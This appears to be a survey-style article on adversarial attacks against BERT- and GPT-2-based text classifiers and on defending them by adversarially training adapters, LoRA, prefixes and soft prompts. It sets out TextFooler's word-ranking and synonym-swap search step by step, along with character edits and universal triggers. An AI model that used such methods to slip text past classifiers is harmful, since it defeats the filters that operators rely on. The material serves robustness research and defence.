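# Adversarial training of adapters and soft prompts in text classifiers

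## Text classifiers, attacks on them, and the small modules trained to defend them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, sport or world news, or favourable or unfavourable film review. From about 2018, developers usually built one by adapting a pretrained language model, a neural network that had already learned the regularities of a language from a very large body of text. BERT and RoBERTa, the two pretrained models that appear most often in this literature, are encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). A small final layer then predicts the label from those vectors.

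A pretrained model can be adapted in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all its weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains only a small set of added or selected parameters and keeps the remaining weights fixed, or frozen. The added parameters can be an adapter (a small network inserted in each layer) or a soft prompt (a few trainable vectors placed in front of the text).

Either way, the classifier gets most ordinary texts right, but a determined person can fool it by changing a word or two. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to raise its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Doing this for a whole model is slow and produces a new full-size copy for every task. To save time and storage, a handful of research groups between 2021 and 2024 tried keeping the pretrained model frozen and training only the added module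 on the altered inputs.

### A film review and two ways to spoil it

To classify the review "Perfect performance by the actor", BERT first splits it into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments, and puts a special marker in front. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller standard version. Twelve layers rework these vectors. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network transforms the result. After the last layer, the classifier multiplies the marker's vector $h$ by a trained matrix $W$ with one row per label, adds a bias $b$, and converts the scores into probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$.

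*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for attacks on language models, includes an example in which a BERT-based classifier labels this review positive with a probability of 99%. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" hardly changes the meaning, but the classifier then labels the review negative with a probability that rounds to 100%.

Misspellings do similar damage. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", whose predicted label changes from positive to negative if either "beautiful" is misspelled as "beuatiful" or "downbeat" loses its "o". A larger test in the paper used SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. A BERT classifier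 labelled 90.3% of these sentences correctly, but only 45.8% after an adversary made one well-chosen character edit in each, which is worse than random guessing. The adversary could change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because people can read words jumbled in this way without much trouble.

Pruthi and colleagues found that splitting words into fragments, as BERT does, makes a classifier more vulnerable to misspellings, even though part of the misspelled word survives. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words turns every unfamiliar spelling into the same "unknown word" token, so an adversary has few distinct inputs to choose from. With fragments, each swap or deletion yields a different input, which gives the adversary more options to try.

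### How an attack program searches

Programs find these alterations by trial and error. Most are black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit texts and see the label probabilities but has no access to the weights. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which produced the "Spotless" review. Most later attacks are variations on its procedure.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the importance of word $w_i$ is $I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i)$, with an extra term if the deletion alone flips the label. Sort the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
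2. For the top word, fetch the 50 nearest words in a set of vectors tuned for synonyms, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Discard candidates with a different part of speech, and candidates that shift the meaning of the whole sentence too far by the measure of a separate sentence encoder.
3. Submit the text with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

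On MR, a set of film reviews averaging 20 words, this attack lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT-base from 86.0% to 11.5%. The program changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, and used 166 queries on each review. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues altered the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

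TextFooler makes some bad substitutions, producing sentences such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and some may change a review's meaning enough that the classifier should change its label. But in a sample of 100 film reviews altered to fool an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. Even if the reviews altered to fool BERT were somewhat worse, changes in meaning could not account for a fall of more than 74 points.

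*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept this loop but changed how it ranks and replaces words. The attack ranks words by masking each one instead of deleting it, then takes replacements from an untuned BERT's predictions for that position. It leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts, so that the suggestions stay close to it. For sentiment tasks it also filters out antonyms, because BERT is about as likely to predict an antonym as a synonym. On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT-Attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with 454 queries per review. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% with 1,134. An earlier genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them, used 6,493 queries and left accuracy at 45.7%, though on a sample of 50 reviews.

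The attacks that matter for the module defences are these eight:

- TextFooler swaps words for neighbours in a vector space built for synonyms.
- PWWS, which Ren et al. (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced, swaps words for synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations.
- BERT-Attack swaps words for BERT's own suggestions in context.
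- BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan presented in *BAE* (2020), also draws on BERT's predictions for masked words and, as *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes it, inserts new words besides replacing old ones.
- DeepWordBug makes small character edits to the words that matter most; Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed it to keep the number of edits low.
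- TextBugger, from *TextBugger* (2018), inserts, deletes, swaps and substitutes characters, and fooled commercial text services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.
- VIPER replaces characters with visual look-alikes from outside the ordinary alphabet. People can still read the text, as its designers found in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019).
- A universal trigger is a short string of tokens that the attacker puts in front of every input alike.

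VIPER and universal triggers don't use the query loop. VIPER replaces each character with a fixed probability, without consulting the classifier. The experiments in *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) set this probability at 0.1 to keep the text legible and at 0.4 for a better chance of success. A universal trigger requires a long search with access to some model's gradients, but the search is done only once. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used triggers to cut accuracy on the entailment examples of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, from 89.94% to 0.55%. Their triggers also worked on models that weren't used in the search. The strings tend to be gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes", which simple filters can catch, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out.

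The same name can refer to different versions of an attack. Morris and colleagues list TextBugger as a black-box attack that edits characters. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, apply the name to an attack that uses the model's gradients and substitutes whole words as well as editing characters.

### What counts as surviving an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. Both are shares of all the test texts, so a text that the model misclassified before the attack also counts as a failure under attack. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack. For BERT on MR, the fall in accuracy from 86.0%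 to 11.5% corresponds to a success rate of about 87%. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) also reports the average number of queries per text, treating a higher number as a sign that the model is harder to break.

Accuracy under attack can slightly overstate a model's robustness. A greedy search fixes one change before looking for the next, so it can miss a combination that would have caused an error. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at or below the reported figure.

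Static evaluation can greatly overstate a model's robustness, because the tester uses texts altered earlier to attack another model instead of searching for ones that fool the defended model. Jin and colleagues measured this difference while studying whether attacks transfer between models. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network and 87.9% of those that had fooled an LSTM. When they attacked BERT directly on the same dataset, its accuracy was 13.6%. An undefended model would therefore have looked robust in a static test. Texts made to attack a model more similar to BERT might well have transferred better, but the gap is large enough to treat static results as much weaker evidence than results from direct attacks.

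Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, found that a plain BERT-base keeps 39.8% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler. Zheng and colleagues report 4.9% for a plain BERT on the same dataset and under the same attack. The first team ran Jin and colleagues' own code on the test set, while the second ran the TextAttack version on the development set. The strictness of the attack's filters alone can change a result considerably. On MR, removing the sentence-similarity check lowered BERT's accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. A defence that reaches 30% could therefore be a clear gain in one paper and worse than no defence in another, so the only safe comparisons are between models that the same team attacked in the same way.

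### Building the attack into training

Adversarial training is a contest between two optimisations. Write $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ for the word vectors of a text $x$ with label $y$, $L$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the trainable weights and $r$ for a perturbation, meaning numbers added to the word vectors. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(\mathrm{emb}(x)+r;\theta),\,y\big)\right].$$

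The inner maximization finds the perturbation, no longer than $\epsilon$, that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data $D$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeating one small step:

$$r \leftarrow \Pi_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\left(r+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad g=\nabla_{r} L\big(f(\mathrm{emb}(x)+r;\theta),\,y\big).$$

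The gradient $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\alpha$ is the length of the step. The projection $\Pi$ shrinks $r$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Although the method's name includes "descent", it changes $r$ to increase the loss. After the last step, the optimiser updates the weights using the perturbed input. Yang and Liu used ten steps with $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\epsilon = 5$, so four steps in a straight line from zero would reach the bound, and the other six could only move along it. Zheng and colleagues took two steps of 0.03 within a bound of 0.1. These bounds apply to different models with different word vectors, so a bound fifty times as large does not mean the perturbations were fifty times as severe.

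Yang and Liu tried two shapes for the allowed region, a separate ball around each word vector and a single ball around all the text's word vectors concatenated. With separate balls of radius $\epsilon$, all 20 words of a short review can move by $\epsilon$ at once, for a combined length of $\sqrt{20}\,\epsilon$, or about 4.5 times $\epsilon$. With a single ball of the same radius, the combined length is at most $\epsilon$, and nearly all of the movement can be in one word.

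If the pretrained model is frozen, the outer minimization is over the module's parameters alone. The inner maximization is unchanged, and each PGD step still requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire frozen network. Training only a module therefore reduces storage by a large factor but training time by a much smaller one.

### Perturbed vectors or altered texts

This mathematics comes from work on images, where adding a small perturbation to an image gives another image. With text, the vectors $\mathrm{emb}(x)+r$ almost never correspond to anything a person could type. Anyone training a text classifier adversarially has to decide how to handle this mismatch.

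One answer is to ignore it and train on embedding-space perturbations as they are. This is fast because gradients guide the search, and the perturbations adapt to the model at every update. But the ball only approximates the changes that attackers make. The ball around "perfect" may contain no other word, not even a synonym like "spotless". And $r$ has exactly one vector for each token of the original text, so it cannot add a token, as a trigger does, or change how a word splits into tokens, as a misspelling usually does.

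The other answer is adversarial data augmentation: run an attack program on the training texts and add what it produces to the training data. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, write the loss for a training example as

$$\lambda\,L(f(x;\theta),y)+(1-\lambda)\max_{\delta\in S}L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y),$$

where $\lambda$ weighs the clean text against the altered one and $S$ is the set of permitted alterations. With embedding-space training $S$ is a ball of vectors. With augmentation it is whatever the chosen attack program can produce, all of it real text, including misspellings and insertions if the program makes them.

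Augmentation also requires a lot of searching. At TextFooler's rate of 166 queries a review, attacking each of MR's 9,000 training reviews once takes about 1.5 million queries. The added texts come from one attack, and Nguyen and Le object that a defender who wants to cover a new attack has to train all over again. Bao and colleagues object that the added texts are fixed, while the attacker runs a new search against the retrained model. Their results support this. Training a whole BERT model on TextFooler's texts raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 39.8% to 48.8% on SST-2, but TextFooler still flipped about 60% of the reviews that the retrained model had classified correctly on MR, and about 47% on SST-2.

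One fix is to regenerate the adversarial texts during training, which the TextAttack library does at intervals. Morris and colleagues tried this on a small LSTM with 3,000 SST-2 examples. Training for twenty epochs (passes through the data) against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but lowered clean accuracy from 77.30% to 61.85%. A result from one small model trained on little data is weak evidence about BERT, but this is a poor trade for anyone whose inputs mostly haven't been attacked.

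Researchers first developed both approaches for whole models, and they judge the modules against full-model methods such as FreeLB, which reduces the computation needed for the PGD steps.

### Four kinds of module and what they weigh

Houlsby and colleagues proposed the adapter in 2019. It takes a token's vector $h$ of size $d$, squeezes it down to a smaller size $m$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, expands the result back to size $d$ and adds it to the original:

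$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}h+b_{\text{down}})+b_{\text{up}}.$$

The two matrices have $2dm$ parameters and the biases have $d+m$. In BERT-base, where $d=768$, a bottleneck of $m=64$ gives $2\times768\times64+768+64=99{,}136$ parameters per adapter. With two adapters in each of the 12 layers, one after the self-attention and one after the feed-forward network, the total is 2,379,264.

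A soft prompt puts $k$ trainable vectors in front of the word vectors without changing the model's layers, so the input becomes $[p_1,\dots,p_k,\mathrm{emb}(x)]$. Gradient descent sets these vectors directly, and they need not match any real word. If each vector has $d$ numbers, the prompt has $k\times d$ trainable parameters, or 10,240 for ten vectors in GPT2-medium, where $d=1{,}024$.

Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, adds trainable vectors at every layer. The activation $h_i$ at position $i$, meaning the vectors that the network holds there across its layers, is

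$$h_i = \begin{cases} P[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position,}\\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $P$ is the trainable prefix, $z_i$ is the token at that position and LM is the frozen language model, here one that reads from left to right. Self-attention works by comparing each token with a "key" vector at every other position and then collecting a "value" vector from it, so a prefix position has to supply one of each per layer. For a prefix of length 10 in the 24 layers of GPT2-medium that makes $10\times24\times2\times1{,}024=491{,}520$ numbers, and at four bytes each a file just under 2 MB. Yang and Liu, who used this configuration, report about the same size for the prefix and 725 MB for the model. While training they computed the prefix from a smaller matrix by way of an extra feed-forward network, because direct optimisation is unstable. Counts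 of trainable parameters that include such a helper network can run far above the size of the file that a user ends up with.

LoRA, from Hu and colleagues, adds to a fixed weight matrix $W$ a trainable one of low rank:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + BAx.$$

For a $d\times d$ matrix, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows ($r$ here is the rank, not a perturbation), so together they have $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$. With rank 8 on the query and value matrices of self-attention in BERT-base, this adds 12,288 parameters per matrix and 294,912 in total. After training, $BA$ can be added to $W$, and the model runs exactly as fast as before.

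| Module | What it adds to | Worked example | Trainable numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Output of attention and feed-forward steps | BERT-base, bottleneck 64 | 2,379,264 | 2.2% |
| LoRA | Fixed weight matrices | BERT-base, rank 8, two matrices per layer | 294,912 | 0.27% |
| Prefix | Keys and values in every layer | GPT2-medium, length 10 | 491,520 | 0.14% |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors | GPT2-medium, length 10 | 10,240 | 0.003% |

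These counts leave out the final layer that predicts the label. The largest module is more than 200 times the size of the smallest, so their capacity to learn a defence differs greatly. Adapters and LoRA change the computation on every token, including the altered one, whereas a soft prompt or prefix affects that token only through self-attention.

### Why put the defence in a module

The general argument for PEFT is that it avoids storing a complete model for every task, which Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) call prohibitive for large models in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. With Yang and Liu's file sizes, ten fully fine-tuned classifiers take up 7.25 GB, while one shared frozen model with ten prefixes takes up about 745 MB. A defence that altered the shared model for one task would lose this saving, because the other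 nine tasks depend on its weights staying the same.

Zheng and colleagues consider a company that already has a classifier in service. To train the whole model adversarially, the company would have to return to the pretrained weights and optimise all 109 million parameters again. Their module has 9.9 million parameters and attaches to the finished classifier. The classifier's own weights never change, so removing the module restores the old behaviour exactly, which is useful if the defence reduces accuracy on ordinary texts.

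That benefit depends on how the module was trained. Yang and Liu's adversarially trained prefix learns the task and the defence together, so removing it leaves no working classifier. This method still needs only a small file added to a shared model, but a company that already uses a fully fine-tuned classifier would have to replace that classifier to adopt the prefix.

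## Whether a frozen encoder is more robust before any adversarial training

If a frozen model with an adversarially trained adapter withstands attacks better than an ordinary fully fine-tuned classifier, the adversarial training may be the reason, but freezing the encoder may also have helped by itself. There are plausible arguments that freezing improves robustness, but there is little direct evidence, and the best-documented experiment on prefixes suggests the opposite.

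### Overfitting and forgetting

Full fine-tuning adjusts more than a hundred million weights, sometimes to fit only a few thousand labelled texts. The model can then learn chance patterns in the wording of the training set, so a small change in wording may flip its prediction. A module with far fewer parameters should be less prone to this. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, give this as a reason to expect adapters to resist attacks.

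The second argument is that fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, whereas a frozen encoder keeps its weights. For example, a pretrained model has learned that "perfect" and "spotless" are used in similar ways, and fine-tuning can overwrite this knowledge if the training labels don't require it. Li (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning*, hypothesises that pretrained features in image classifiers are also more robust. For text, *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that adapting models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to detect hate speech and bias often made them more vulnerable even as their ordinary scores improved. The effect was weaker in larger models. But the paper also covers LoRA, so the harm may come from adapting a model to a narrow task, regardless of which weights are trained.

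Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied forgetting most closely in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, using models with all weights trainable. They measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values during adversarial training on IMDB. The distance kept growing as training went on, and it was larger when the loss put more emphasis on robustness. They say the weights move further because the model has to fit altered texts that look unlike the pretraining text, and because adversarial training often takes several times as many steps as normal fine-tuning.

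Their remedy rewards the model for keeping information from the original. Let $S$ be the features that the model computes as it trains, $T$ the features that the untouched pretrained model computes for the same text, and $Y$ the label. The method tries to maximise

$$I(S;Y,T)=I(S;Y)+I(S;T\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second rewards features that still reveal what the pretrained model would have computed, among texts with the same label. In practice a weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term.

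Adding this term to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 3.2 points across BERT and RoBERTa, two datasets and two attacks. So forgetting does some damage, but most of the robustness came from adversarial training. For BERT on IMDB under a genetic attack, adversarial training raised accuracy from 38.1% to 74.8%, and the extra term raised it to 77.2%. Retaining more of the pretrained model didn't always help, since tripling $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 76.2%.

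Dong and colleagues also tried penalizing the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones, which is the closest of their methods to freezing. The penalty lowered accuracy under attack in six of eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Apparently it helps to preserve what the model computes, but keeping the weights close is a poor way to do so.

This weakens the case for freezing. An adapter only adds a correction to the original features, and Han and colleagues infer from this that an adapted model stays close to the original. But nothing keeps that correction small. An adapter in the first layer changes the input to the eleven layers above it, and those layers can then produce quite different outputs with the same weights.

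The forgetting argument for freezing the encoder is also weaker before adversarial training than during it. Dong and colleagues note that normal fine-tuning causes less forgetting than adversarial fine-tuning, and their method without the adversarial part improved RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by only about 0.3 points.

### Adapters on BERT

Han and colleagues trained adapters in BERT-base in two stages, keeping the rest of the encoder frozen. In the first stage, the adapters learned to fill in masked words in the task's own texts, without labels. BERT was also pretrained to fill in masked words, so the adapters should learn corrections that fit the features around them. In the second stage, they learned to predict the labels. Neither stage used adversarially altered texts.

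Their main concern was stability. The results of full fine-tuning can vary a good deal with the random seed, but in ten runs on RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the models with adapters varied much less. The first training stage also improved ordinary accuracy. Adapters trained on labels alone scored below full fine-tuning on eight of the nine language tasks in GLUE, while adapters trained in both stages scored above it on eight and tied on the ninth. The differences on SST-2 were small: 92.32% for full fine-tuning, 91.97% for adapters trained on labels alone and 92.78% for the two-stage method.

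The evidence on robustness is a single graph. It plots how often PWWS, the attack that uses WordNet synonyms, succeeds on SST-2 as the amount of masked-word training increases. The attack succeeds less often with adapters than without them. Han and colleagues don't state the size of the gap in their text, and they tried no other attack or dataset. Later papers nevertheless cite the result as evidence that adapters are robust in general.

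The graph also compares models during masked-word training, which is not how most people fine-tune BERT. Han and colleagues find that when all of BERT's weights are trained this way, the model overfits after 20,000 steps and loses some of its original knowledge, while the adapter version keeps improving. Some of the adapters' advantage under attack may therefore come from the damage this training did to the full model. An adapter trained in the ordinary way may not have the same advantage.

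### Prefixes on GPT-2

Yang and Liu provide a more detailed comparison, although it is not the main subject of their paper. They trained GPT2-medium on SST-2 without adversarial examples, once by full fine-tuning for 9 epochs and once by prefix-tuning for 100, and attacked both models in five ways. One attack, SCPN, paraphrases the whole sentence without querying the classifier.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning | Difference |
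|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.68 | 92.48 | −1.20 |
| PWWS | 24.77 | 16.64 | −8.13 |
| VIPER | 4.61 | 1.92 | −2.69 |
| SCPN | 30.15 | 31.58 | +1.43 |
| TextBugger | 17.74 | 8.84 | −8.90 |
| Universal trigger | 23.89 | 5.05 | −18.84 |

The prefix model was less robust than the fully fine-tuned model against four of the five attacks. Its small lead under SCPN could be due to chance on a test set of 1,821 sentences, but the gaps under PWWS, TextBugger and the trigger are far too large for that. Lower clean accuracy explains little of the difference, because PWWS flipped about 82% of the sentences that the prefix model had classified correctly, against 74% for the fully fine-tuned model. Han and colleagues also used PWWS on this dataset and got the opposite result.

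Yang and Liu suggest that prefixes are hard to optimise. With so few trainable parameters, the prefix needed many more epochs to learn the task, and the same difficulty might leave it with a fragile solution, though this is a guess. For lack of time, they ran the comparison on only one dataset. They also report only one result for each method, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary with the random seed.

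*Small Data, Big Noise*, by Cohen, Simai and Shaham, likewise starts from the view that current PEFT methods often struggle with noise. *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that PEFT can reach only a strict subset of the models that full fine-tuning can reach, and that this restriction makes PEFT more susceptible to perturbations. It supports the theory with experiments on 15 datasets and 11 adversarial test sets.

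The subset claim holds for LoRA because full fine-tuning can make any change to a weight matrix that LoRA can, so the most robust fully fine-tuned model is at least as robust as the most robust LoRA model. But ordinary training minimizes loss on clean texts rather than maximizing robustness, and restricting the weight changes could just as well prevent a fragile solution, as the overfitting argument predicts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a frozen encoder is more robust in practice.

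### Fragility from a new output layer

In both kinds of training, the developer usually replaces the part of the model that predicts words with a new output layer that has random weights, and this might cause the damage. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) kept the word predictor. They added a phrase such as "The statement is", followed by a blank, and trained the model to fill the blank with "positive" or "negative". This is not a frozen-model method, because they trained every weight of the pretrained model.

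They used four such phrases, or templates, for each task. If $z_t(a)$ is the model's score for word $a$ in the blank of template $t$, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{a\in A_c} z_t(a),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of templates and $A_c$ the set of words that stand for the class. In the main experiments each class had just one word. The templates are ordinary text, not soft prompts.

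With RoBERTa-base, this raised accuracy under attack by about 8 points on average over three datasets and four attacks, and clean accuracy stayed almost the same on two of the three datasets. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on SST-2, from 42.9% to 51.5% on AG News (news stories on four topics) and from 28.2% to 42.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). GPT-2's accuracy also rose, from 20.2% to 28.7% on BoolQ and from 27.6% to 31.4% on AG News. Prediction with the four templates took about 1.45 times as long as with one.

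These gains required no adversarial training. Raman and colleagues propose two causes, and they changed one part of the model at a time to test them. The first is the random output layer. With probabilities $p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ and the correct label written as a vector $y$ with a single 1, the gradient that reaches the encoder's output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W^{\top}(p-y).$$

If $W$ is random, the first updates push the encoder's features in arbitrary directions, and the encoder may lose useful features before $W$ has learned anything. RoBERTa's standard output layer makes this worse because it adds a random 768 by 768 matrix before the final one.

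The second proposed cause is the mismatch between tasks. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, not to classify text through a new layer.

| Version of RoBERTa-base | BoolQ under TextFooler | AG News under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Standard output layer | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Extra random matrix removed | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Final matrix fitted first, no extra matrix | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| Final matrix fitted first, extra matrix kept | 33.9 | 44.2 |
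| Answer words scored at the front marker | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, four templates | 42.9 | 51.5 |

There is good evidence that the random matrix reduces robustness. Removing it raised accuracy under attack by 9 points on BoolQ and 4 on AG News, and putting it back into a model with a fitted final layer lost some of the gain. Clean accuracy on BoolQ stayed between 80.6% and 82.4% in all seven versions, so better performance on the task itself doesn't explain the differences under attack.

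The evidence for the mismatch is weaker than Raman and colleagues suggest. With one template, filling in the blank was no better on BoolQ than removing the extra matrix, and only 2 points better on AG News. Most of the remaining advantage appeared when they averaged over four templates, which may help just because an attacker has to mislead four predictions at once. Filling in the blank had no advantage on a RoBERTa without pretraining (11.7% against 14.8% on BoolQ), which shows that the benefit depends on pretraining. But that model also has no pretrained features for a random layer to spoil, so the result is consistent with either cause.

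The choice of answer words made little difference. When "jack" and "john" stood for the two answers on BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.1%, compared with 42.9% with sensible words.

Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, give another reason to doubt that a text prompt alone helps much. They trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on only 64 examples per class, again without freezing the encoder, and tested it on AdvGLUE, a set of altered GLUE texts that people had checked for validity. LM-BFF, a method that uses a prompt and worked examples, averaged 81.4% on clean texts, compared with 66.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on equally few examples. On altered texts the two were almost equal, at 51.3% and 50.9%. PET, which combines models trained with different prompts, reached 57.2% on the altered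 texts, so combining prompts seems to have helped here as well.

Nookala and colleagues rank the methods by relative drop, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses on altered texts. Ordinary few-shot fine-tuning was the most robust by this measure, with a drop of 23.1%, compared with 35.3% for fine-tuning on the full training set. Yet the fully trained model had the highest accuracy on the altered texts, at 59.3%. The few-shot model had a small drop mainly because it had less accuracy to lose. AdvGLUE is also a fixed set of texts, so these figures don't measure how the models would perform against a new search for adversarial examples.

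### What a new module inherits

Adapters also add new parameters. The randomly initialized matrix in RoBERTa's output layer has 589,824 weights, and a set of adapters with a bottleneck of 64 has about four times as many. If new parameters were harmful in proportion to their number, adapters should do more harm than a new output layer.

But how the parameters are initialized probably matters more than how many there are. Developers normally start an adapter's $W_{\text{up}}$ close to zero, so it initially passes the features through almost unchanged, and they start LoRA's matrix $B$ at exactly zero. Neither disturbs the encoder on the first step the way a random output matrix does. A prefix has no equally natural neutral start, because self-attention divides a fixed total weight among all positions, and ten added positions immediately take some of that weight from the real words.

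A classifier with adapters usually still gets a new, randomly initialized output layer, but when the encoder is frozen, the arbitrary gradients from that layer can't change the pretrained weights. They can only push the module in a bad direction early in training. Raman and colleagues' account therefore gives a reason to expect freezing to help if the module recovers, but they didn't train any modules, so this is still a prediction.

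Yang and Liu's prefix model had no new output layer, yet the PWWS attack still cut its accuracy to 16.64%. The model predicted the label as the next word using GPT-2's pretrained output matrix, a task close to pretraining, and its prefix started from GPT-2's own word vectors. A random output layer may be one source of fragility, but a model can be fragile without one.

### What could reconcile the results

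The kind of module is probably part of the explanation. Han and colleagues' adapters act directly on an altered word, which a prefix can't do, and the prefix in Yang and Liu's experiment had only about a fifth as many parameters as a standard set of adapters. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. It found that random noise and missing pixels hurt a model with trained prompt vectors more than models with the three other kinds of module. These disturbances were random rather than adversarial, and they were applied to images, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks on text.

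The pretrained models also differed, which can matter more than the training method. When Nookala and colleagues applied the same few-shot method to two encoders of similar size, RoBERTa-large classified 58.8% of the altered SST-2 texts correctly and BERT-large only 29.9%, though their accuracies on clean texts were less than 4 points apart. Some of this gap may depend on which models the altered texts were made to fool. Even so, a result for adapters in BERT may not hold for adapters in another encoder, let alone for prefixes in GPT-2.

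A third difference is that Han and colleagues trained their adapters to predict masked words in the task's texts before using any labels, while Yang and Liu's prefix had no such stage. If this stage made the adapters robust, adapters trained on labels alone, which most people use, might be no more robust than the prefix.

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "robust". Cho and colleagues found that PEFT methods were more robust than full fine-tuning on GPT-J, the largest model they tried, but they were testing whether a classifier can recognise requests that belong to none of its classes. On a set of banking questions, full fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 93.73 and the PEFT methods scored between 93.99 and 95.83, where 100 means perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar requests. Nobody had altered the requests to fool the model, so a classifier could do well on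 this test and still mislabel a film review after one word is replaced with a synonym.

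## Adversarial training of prefixes, and correcting the prefix at test time

Adversarial training has plenty of room to improve an ordinary prefix. In Yang and Liu's tests on GPT2-medium, a standard prefix was less robust than full fine-tuning against four of their five attacks. Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu also found prefix-tuning less robust than full fine-tuning on noisy financial texts in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*.

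Yang and Liu tried training the prefix on perturbed inputs and adjusting it for each batch of texts at test time. The first remedy helped against some attacks but made training much slower. The second gave far higher scores, but the attacks had probably altered the texts to fool the uncorrected prefix.

### Training the prefix on perturbed word vectors

GPT2-medium is a decoder, a model that processes text from left to right and predicts the next word, so it needs a different set-up from an encoder such as BERT. Each input contains the text, a fixed question and a marker that prompts for the answer, and the model predicts the label as the next word. In Yang and Liu's example, the review "Remember it." is followed by the question "is this review negative or positive?". The model predicts "positive", but if an attacker changes the first "m" in "Remember" to a "k", it predicts "negative".

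For each batch, Yang and Liu ran their ten PGD steps on the word vectors of the review, within a radius of 5, and left the question and the prefix unperturbed. They then updated the prefix alone, once, to lower the loss on the perturbed vectors, so the prefix never trained on unaltered text.

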